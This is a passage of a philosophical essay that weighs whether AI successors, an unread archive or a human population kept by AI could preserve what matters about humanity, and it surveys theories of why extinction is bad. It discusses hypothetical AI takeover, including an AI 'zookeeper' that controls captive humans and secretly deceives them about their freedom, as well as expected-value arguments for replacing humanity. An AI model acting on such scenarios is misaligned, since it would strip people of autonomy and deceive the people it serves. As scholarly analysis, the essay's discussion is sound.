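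Some AI behaviour has outlasted the system that produced it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a volatile and hostile character that called itself Sydney. People who found Sydney funny or alarming posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that even models from other companies easily slip into the character after a few lines of prompting.

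Gilestro's six-generation experiment shows that skills can also be passed on deliberately from one model to the next. Each new model started from its parent, learned a new skill and practised old ones on stored examples. By the end, the uncombined models averaged about 80% accuracy on six skills. These skills, which included answering science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to, are only a small part of a culture. The practice examples also came from human datasets.

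### Whose practice it would be

Given these results, successionists can reasonably reject the claim that an AI culture could only be an archive. Groups of AI agents can already teach, correct and change what they do, at least a little, so they have the beginnings of a living practice. The experiments are short and narrow, but nothing in principle seems to prevent such groups from keeping up a tradition for centuries.

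If AI systems carried on a human tradition, it would not follow that the tradition was still ours. A practice can pass to new groups of people. Most English speakers today live outside England, and they still speak English. But they or their ancestors learned it from people who already spoke it and could answer them. An AI that learned English from us would meet that condition too, at least at first. If the last humans died, AI systems could change the language, as speakers of any living language can, but no human speakers would be left to object.

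AI systems could go on proving theorems and playing chess much as we do, but it is harder to see how they could carry on practices that depend on human bodies and relationships. They could discuss bread recipes, but if nobody ate the bread, they would have no reason to argue about whether it needed more salt. They could sing a lullaby perfectly, but there would be no child to put to sleep. Robots might stage these activities, as actors do, but it would be strange to call this the same practice. AI systems might instead develop customs around things that matter to them, such as how to combine two models or when to trust another agent's work. That could be a real culture, and people who value culture of any kind might be glad of it, but much of it would no longer be human culture.

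### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues think we could lose our influence over culture even while we are still alive. They see this as part of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI.

Ideas and customs compete for people's attention and have always depended on people to spread them. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. But if a custom does too much damage, the community that practises it fails, and the custom usually disappears with it. This has roughly limited how harmful human culture can become to humans.

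AI could end culture's dependence on people by producing, spreading and consuming culture itself. Ideas would then spread if AI systems could easily understand them and pass them on, whether or not those ideas helped people. An ideology that was disastrous for humans could keep spreading after its human followers had died. AI systems could also try out new ideas much faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones.

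Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which human culture flourishes but matters less and less. They compare it to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In the worst case, culture would operate mainly for and between AI systems, and people would no longer understand it or benefit from it.

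The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members are celibate, show that a custom that produces no new people can run out of carriers. They depended on converts and orphans, and when these stopped coming, the sect dwindled almost to nothing. But the decline took well over a century. Slavery lasted for thousands of years because it ruined the lives of the slaves without destroying the societies that kept them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the protection was far from perfect. If it was as weak as these examples suggest, losing it would matter less, although even a weak limit on the very worst ideas could matter a great deal.

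In *A more interesting upside of AI*, Underwood gives a reason to expect people to remain involved. He calls human disagreement a "load-bearing part of the system" because any system for making important decisions develops blind spots and needs independent critics. He thinks this independence requires legal persons who can't edit or delete one another, and he doubts that quarrelsome human societies will grant legal personhood to something anyone can copy. This is a good argument about courts and research funding. It is weaker for songs, jokes and friendships, which don't need legal persons to argue over them. People may turn to AI for these because it is cheap and patient.

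Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. If the institutions that people depend on were breaking down, the chip factories and power grids that AI systems need to survive might break down too. That would be a problem for the most extreme scenario, in which people can't meet their basic needs, but not for the milder one, in which the economy does very well.

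Gilestro's results suggest that AI systems carrying on human culture would need little fresh material from people to avoid model collapse. A modest amount of human data does much to prevent collapse, and old data from an archive can provide much of that benefit. AI systems would need living people mainly to learn what people now think, and they would have little reason to want that unless they cared about us or still had to sell us something.

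If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI systems might have been reshaping human culture for generations before the last humans died, favouring whatever was easiest for AI to pass on. The culture they inherited would then already be largely their own, whereas advocates of the heir argument tend to imagine AI inheriting human culture as it is today.

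## What would be lost if only records or AI remained

AI systems might one day keep up a rich culture with no humans left. Whether that would be a disaster, a consolation or an improvement depends on why human extinction would be bad in the first place, and philosophers disagree about this. Their disagreements are easier to see if we apply each theory to the same four futures:

- The unread library: humans have died out, nobody else exists to read, and every record survives on the Moon.
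- The kept population: AI runs the world and keeps 10,000 humans. They are healthy and comfortable, but the AI decides where they live, how many children they have and what they may build.
- The AI successors: humans have died out, and AI systems formed from human culture carry on without them.
- Self-directed humanity: billions of people go on running their own affairs, with AI to help them.

The scenario of a kept human population comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), where he calls the AI a "zookeeper". He suggests that it might keep some humans as a curiosity, as we keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Tegmark's captives are unhappy, but this version makes them comfortable because every theory can explain what is wrong with misery.

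### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. An AI might kill everyone within a week, or it might persuade everyone by honest argument to have no children, so that the last person dies peacefully 120 years later. The first process is horrifying and the second is mostly harmless, but both end in the same state.

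Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct violently would be terrible. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the state of being extinct is bad too. Derek Parfit, who held a view of this kind, thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

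Under equivalence views, we can't rank the four futures until we know how each came about. If the last people freely chose to have no children, the unread library would involve no loss. The kept population could then be the worst of the four, because the AI's rules might harm the people in it.

Torres, who broadly accepts an equivalence view, points out that the last generation would suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because they couldn't comfort one another, as people often do, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. So an equivalence theorist could have a reason to build the Moon library even if nobody ever opened it, provided it consoled people who knew they were the last.

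The main objection is that even a peaceful end to humanity seems a loss. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". It is hard to believe that nothing would be lost, even if "crime" seems the wrong word for billions of private decisions. Many equivalence theorists rely on the assumption that nobody can wrong people who are merely possible. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge that assumption in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*.

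A few philosophers think human extinction would be an improvement. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody misses it. By this reasoning, the unread library would be the best of the four futures, and conscious AI successors would be about as regrettable as more people. But most of us are glad to have been born and have little reason to accept his premise.

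### Happy successors

Under total utilitarianism, one world is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. Torres cites a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who assumed that humanity would last another 10 million years with a steady population and lifetimes of 100 years. That is 100,000 successive lifetimes, so a population of 5 billion gives 500 trillion future people.

On this theory, the unread library is worth nothing because it contains no wellbeing. A kept population of 10,000 people would produce about a billion lives over the same 10 million years, or one for every 500,000 lives in Sagan's future. AI successors might produce far more wellbeing than humans, because they could be happier and more numerous. Some writers estimate that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If the theory is right and the successors are conscious and happy,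 replacing us could be a great improvement.

Many people object that we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton adds that the theory can't explain why it matters so much more to save a utopian future than a dystopian one. For example, a dystopia of 100 trillion lives barely worth living, valued at 1 each, would outweigh a utopia of a trillion excellent lives valued at 50 each. In the same way, a huge population of barely contented AI systems could outrank a flourishing humanity.

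Someone might therefore hold that adding happy lives makes the world neither better nor worse. This seems to protect us from replacement, because the successors' happiness could never make up for our deaths, but Frick discusses an objection from the philosopher John Broome that weakens this protection. Suppose we could create an AI with a good life or one with a slightly better life. If both options were exactly as good as creating nothing, they would be equally good, but the second is plainly better. So "neutral" has to mean something looser, perhaps that we can't rank a world with the AI against a world without it. But then we may also be unable to rank a world where we create the AI and harm somebody against one where we do neither. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because adding the AI can prevent us from judging the world worse overall, despite the harm. Anyone who wants to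 rule out replacement probably needs a separate principle against harming people who already exist.

### Keeping what already exists

Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Mogensen groups him with the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who also wanted to conserve valuable things that already exist.

On Frick's view, we have no reason to want as many people as possible at once, but it matters how humanity survives. Finneron-Burns quotes Frick as saying that we have reason to want humanity to flourish, not just to see that it "grimly soldiers on". The kept population's survival would have some value on this view, since its members could reason, make art and remember their history. AI successors with the same capacities might have final value too, but they would be something new, and humanity would still be gone.

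Frick says that cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it, and we can protect the Great Sphinx without wanting more Sphinxes. Finneron-Burns objects that humans die, so humanity can last only if people keep having children. If the value belongs to individual humans, we could respect it and still let the species end, but if it belongs to humanity as a whole, we need to know what that whole is. Frick told her he did not mean to allow extinction.

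A choir may help resolve this difficulty. It consists of singers organized in a certain way, and its members can want it to last, and recruit for that reason, without wanting more choirs. But suppose the choir replaces its retiring singers with machines, one at a time. Some people would say the choir had survived, and others that it had ended when the last human singer left. We need to settle this disagreement before we can use Frick's view to judge whether AI successors would sustain humanity.

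Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* that we have reason to keep particular valuable things even if we could replace them with something somewhat better. He had owned the same eraser for decades and didn't want a new one, even one just like it. That was a personal attachment, but he thought some things, such as an old college, deserve the same loyalty because they are valuable in themselves.

This is probably the clearest reason for rejecting Shiller's proposal to make way for better minds. It applies even if the successors would be better, though Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh it.

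Cohen's view also seems to give records more value than Frick's does, because a manuscript or a painting is itself an existing thing of value. But the Moon library contains copies, and a scan of a Vermeer can't replace the canvas for someone who cares about that particular object. The originals are on Earth, where they would decay without people to look after them. Torres credits Mary Shelley as the first to describe this loss, in *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator mourns poetry, sculpture, music and laughter.

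Critics of Cohen ask why things should get an advantage just because they came first. Seventy million years ago, his principle would have favoured the dinosaurs over us. Cohen could reply that this would have wronged nobody, since we didn't exist yet. But his principle would start to protect AI successors as soon as they existed and were valuable. It is an argument against building our replacements, and gives much less guidance about what to do once they are here.

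### Values that need someone to carry them on

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. He thinks many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless, even though your own life would be no shorter. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, in the sense that the prospect of humanity's disappearance does more to undermine our ability to care about other things than the prospect of our own death does.

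We can test the heir argument by changing the story so that the asteroid kills every human but leaves a community of AI systems unharmed. The cancer researcher's work is still pointless. A mathematician might carry on, because somebody could use the proof. A composer's choice may depend on whether the AI systems would enjoy the music or just store it. So AI successors could preserve the point of some human activities, but not of those whose point is to help other humans.

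The unread library would preserve even less. Torres quotes Scheffler's list of what would disappear with us, including graceful dancing, intimate friendship, hilarious jokes and gestures of kindness. A library could describe all of these, but they exist only while somebody is taking part, as MacIntyre said of the goods internal to practices. The kept population would still have friends and jokes, though its members would need the AI's permission to pursue many of their larger ambitions.

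Mark Johnston compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor depends on the next. Humanity will certainly end one day. If what each generation does has value only because of the generation after it, then what the last generation does has no value, and neither does what any earlier generation did. Scheffler can answer that most activities need some successors but not an endless series of them. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable eventually, but nobody gives up cancer research for that reason. This answer seems right, but it doesn't tell us how many generations are enough.

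Handfield also thinks the main reasons to prolong the species come from people's attachments and projects, especially those of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species at some point. If so, our descendants may face a tragic conflict between what they owe one another and what would be best overall. A total utilitarian and a follower of Scheffler could then both be right about the reasons they describe, and the people who had to choose would do something regrettable either way.

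### Debts to the past and unfinished work

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that letting humanity end would wrong our forebears, even if everybody agreed to it. Our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

Finneron-Burns (2021) replies that it isn't clear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. If a soldier died to save his village, and the village lasted another century before its last inhabitants moved away, his sacrifice seems to have achieved its purpose. She also says the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence. Another difficulty is that our forebears made sacrifices for many things, including empires and persecutions that we are right not to continue.

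If we do have such debts, AI successors might meet some of them. A monk who ruined his eyesight copying manuscripts might be glad of any reader. But the soldier died for his neighbours' children, and a community of AI systems wouldn't be much of a substitute for them. The unread library wouldn't meet even our debt to the monk. The philosopher Günther Anders, whom Torres quotes, said that our extinction would bring everyone in the past a "second death", because nobody would remember them. The library wouldn't prevent this, because it would contain their names but there would be no mind to remember them.

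Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that it would be a shame for humanity's story to stop while important work remained. Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, which comes from continuing something good, from progress-value, which comes from getting closer to a worthwhile goal. Art has no end point, but science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, which people can get closer to completing. He compares such projects to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the team's victory even though they died long before it.

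No one continues the work recorded in an unread library, but AI successors could take it up and might progress faster than we did. Would that count as humanity's success? Knutzen writes about future human beings carrying the baton, but he also says it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mostly about our own contribution to the result. By that standard, it would be a little odd to insist that whoever finishes the work be human. His view is therefore one of the more favourable to the heir argument, at least for science.

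If an AI kept a population of humans captive and already understood physics, the captives could rediscover the laws of nature, but this would add nothing to what was already known. They might still enjoy it, as people enjoy a crossword that somebody else has already solved.

The obvious objection to Knutzen's theory is that extinction would no longer be bad once the work was finished. Knutzen accepts this and presents his theory as only part of the explanation. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, thinks Knutzen concedes too much. Susan Wolf says a person's life gains meaning from actively engaging in worthwhile projects they care about. If humanity's history gains meaning in the same way, then art and the defence of justice count as well as science, and these never end. Even a species that had never started such a project would have a reason to survive and begin one.

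Masny also denies that a long history is better in itself. He thinks history would be about equally meaningful whether billions of people completed science in 50 years or the same number took 5,000 years, given equal effort and cooperation. If he is right, the theory resembles total utilitarianism, with meaning in place of happiness, and a short, brilliant AI civilization could be worth as much as a long human one.

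### The unread library

The record argument works only if records are valuable even if nobody ever uses them. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the best-known argument that things can be valuable even if nobody experiences them. Moore asks us to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one.

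If G. E. Moore was right in *Principia Ethica*, something can be good with nobody there to appreciate it. But he also wrote in that book that unseen beauty is worth almost nothing compared with somebody's enjoyment of it. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912), he thought that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness.

A library is also a worse candidate than a landscape for having value when no one is there to appreciate it. Moore's mountains are beautiful to look at, but the shapes of the letters aren't what make *Anna Karenina* good. Suppose one disc on the Moon holds all the world's literature, and another holds meaningless marks that look much the same under a microscope. With no readers left, what would make the first disc better than the second?

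We could answer that somebody might still read the literature. But then the disc's value depends on how likely it is to find readers. This supports the backup argument, but the record argument was supposed to hold even if nobody reads the records. Knutzen similarly describes people forming a chain of lights that would look lovely from space, though nobody is there to see it and the participants get nothing from it. He says there would be no point in making it.

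A better answer is that people wrote the words on the literature disc and meant something by them, and this stays true after the last reader has died. The disc would be valuable as a memorial, like a gravestone on an abandoned island.

A thought experiment from 1973 gives this answer some support. The philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing around him. Many people think he would be doing wrong, though no other person is left to suffer. They would probably say the same if he burned the last library. But they may be condemning his contempt for what other people made, or doubting he could know that nobody would ever come to read the books. Neither reason applies if a meteorite destroys the library a million years after the last person dies, and that loss seems a slight pity at most.

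So a record might have a little final value, though reasonable people can disagree about how much. The record argument still fails. A gravestone may be worth protecting for its own sake, but it doesn't keep anybody alive, and most theories value humanity for something that living or thinking beings do.

### People kept by AI

Sauchelli cites a paper by Herman Cappelen and colleagues that counts "loss of autonomy" as one way humanity could fail to survive. By that definition, humanity would be gone even if 10,000 people lived on in comfort but without autonomy. This is too strong, because a people that loses its independence hasn't died out, and some peoples have regained it. But the definition is a useful corrective to the idea that humanity is safe as long as a few people are kept alive.

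How bad the arrangement would be depends heavily on whether the people could change it. If they could replace the AI, leave its territory or have as many children as they liked, the AI would be more like a powerful government than a zookeeper. Ten thousand people who doubled their numbers every 50 years would reach more than 10 billion in 1,000 years. If the AI held them at 10,000 forever, most of what total utilitarians and followers of Frick hope for would never happen.

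The AI might also hide what it was doing, so that its captives believed they were free. They would seem to run their own science, politics and exploration, but the AI would secretly decide how far each could go. In theories where only how life feels matters, there is nothing wrong with this. Most people would object, and would want to know the truth even if it made them less happy.

In an open letter to future AI systems, Chakrabarti (2025) gives some reasons to keep us. One is that an AI can't be sure it will never want humans. It could wipe us out and recreate us later, but this would probably take a lot of resources, possibly more than leaving us alone, and would make the new humans less inclined to trust it. The argument is sensible, but an AI that kept us only for this reason wouldn't need to keep billions of people or let anyone be free. A small breeding group and a good archive would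 be enough.

A kept population is still much better than an unread library on almost every theory. It contains people who love one another and can enjoy their lives, and they or their descendants might one day win their independence.

### How much depends on AI consciousness

Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. For a total utilitarian, whether AI successors are conscious is the most important fact about them. On this view, a future in which they feel nothing is worth no more than the unread library, however much they do, and one in which they feel mostly pain is worth less.

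Very large numbers can make this uncertainty seem unimportant. Suppose a successor civilization would be a million times as valuable as ours if its members were conscious, and worth nothing otherwise. A total utilitarian who multiplies value by probability would prefer it to humanity even if the chance that they were conscious was only one in 500,000. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the multiplication. It also means that Shiller's conclusion could hold even if his assumptions are very doubtful.

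For Cohen, whether AI is conscious hardly affects the case against replacing humans with it. Even the happiest successors would not be the particular thing we had reason to keep. Equivalence theorists would care if the successors suffered, as they would if anyone did, but that suffering would have no bearing on whether humans had lost anything by dying out.

Other theories fall in between. Friendship is part of what Scheffler wants to continue, but it seems to require feeling, so AI systems without feelings could at best imitate it. Kaczmarek and Beard speak of sacrifices for the good of posterity, but it is doubtful whether anything can be good for a system with no experiences. Science is harder to classify because an unconscious system could produce a complete and correct theory of physics, but it is unclear whether anybody would then understand nature, which is the goal Knutzen describes.

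Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose that we prepare artificial heirs in case a catastrophe makes human extinction likely, and that these heirs should at least be conscious or rational. They suggest that successors without consciousness could still pass on our knowledge to any aliens who visited the Earth. That would be worth something, but it treats the successors as an archive, whose value would depend on somebody else coming to use it.

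### The value of waiting

Even someone who expects AI successors to be better than us has a reason not to hurry. Suppose a future in which humanity directs itself is worth 1. Suppose also that there is a 0.7 chance that AI successors would be conscious and flourishing, making their future worth 1.5, and a 0.3 chance that their future would be worth 0.

Replacing humanity now has an expected value of 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.05, which is slightly better than the value of 1 from carrying on as we are. But if we could wait and find out whether the successors would flourish, we could replace ourselves if they would, getting 1.5, and otherwise carry on, getting 1. The expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.35, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

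Waiting is worth 0.30 more than replacement now because it makes it possible to avoid an irreversible mistake. If the bad outcome were a world of suffering worth −1, replacement now would be worth 0.75, while waiting would still be worth 1.35.

The example measures everything on one scale of value, which a total utilitarian would accept but Cohen would not. It also depends on humanity surviving the wait and still being able to choose afterward. Most importantly, it depends on our learning the truth by waiting. If the chance of that is only 10%, and we would replace ourselves anyway if we didn't learn it, the advantage of waiting falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

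An imperfect test would still help a good deal. Suppose it gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever was true. We would replace ourselves only if the successors passed, and the expected value would be 0.63 × 1.5 + 0.34 × 1 = 1.285. (The successors would flourish and pass with a probability of 0.63, and they would fail, rightly or wrongly, with a probability of 0.34.)

A successionist can reply that delay loses a lot of value. While we wait, stars burn out and distant galaxies move out of reach, and each might have supported an enormous number of happy minds. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile as long as it loses less than about 22% of the future's value. Losing that much would take a very long time if the future might last for billions of years. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the usual source for this argument, concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one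 percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

A better argument for haste is that humanity might lose the choice altogether. A war might destroy civilization, or a careless company might release a much worse successor. If each year of waiting carried a 1% chance of losing everything, the advantage of waiting would be gone after about 25 years. But that risk is also a reason to make such disasters less likely, and replacing humanity is a drastic way to do that.

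Humanity may not have to choose between waiting and being replaced. Suppose AI successors took 99% of the world's resources now and left 1% to a human population that could recover everything if the successors turned out to feel nothing. If value is proportional to resources, the expected value is 0.7 × (0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 1) + 0.3 × 1, or about 1.35. This is nearly the expected value with perfect information, and it involves little delay. But it depends on the AI systems giving the world back when asked, which they wouldn't do if they kept humans the way a zookeeper keeps animals. Chakrabarti asks AI systems to consider a similar point, that if they think conscious AI would be valuable and aren't conscious themselves, they should at least wait until humans have had a chance to create it.

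### The four futures compared

The table shows the most likely verdict on each of the four futures under each theory. The verdicts are based on the assumptions that all four futures came about peacefully, that the AI successors are conscious and happy, and that the kept population is comfortable but can't win its freedom.

| What matters | Unread library | Kept population | AI successors | Self-directed humanity |
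|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering and early death (equivalence views) | No loss | Bad if the rules harm people | No loss | Depends on how people fare |
| Total wellbeing | Worth nothing | Worth very little | Possibly the best | Very good |
| Humanity's final value | Lost | Partly sustained | Probably lost, though something new has value | Sustained |
| Particular valuable things | Mostly copies remain | Partly kept | Mostly lost | Kept |
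| Values that need participants | Lost | Many continue | Some continue | Continue |
| Duties to the past | Unmet | Partly met | Disputed | Met |
| Unfinished projects | Work stops | Little left to add | Work may be finished | Work continues |
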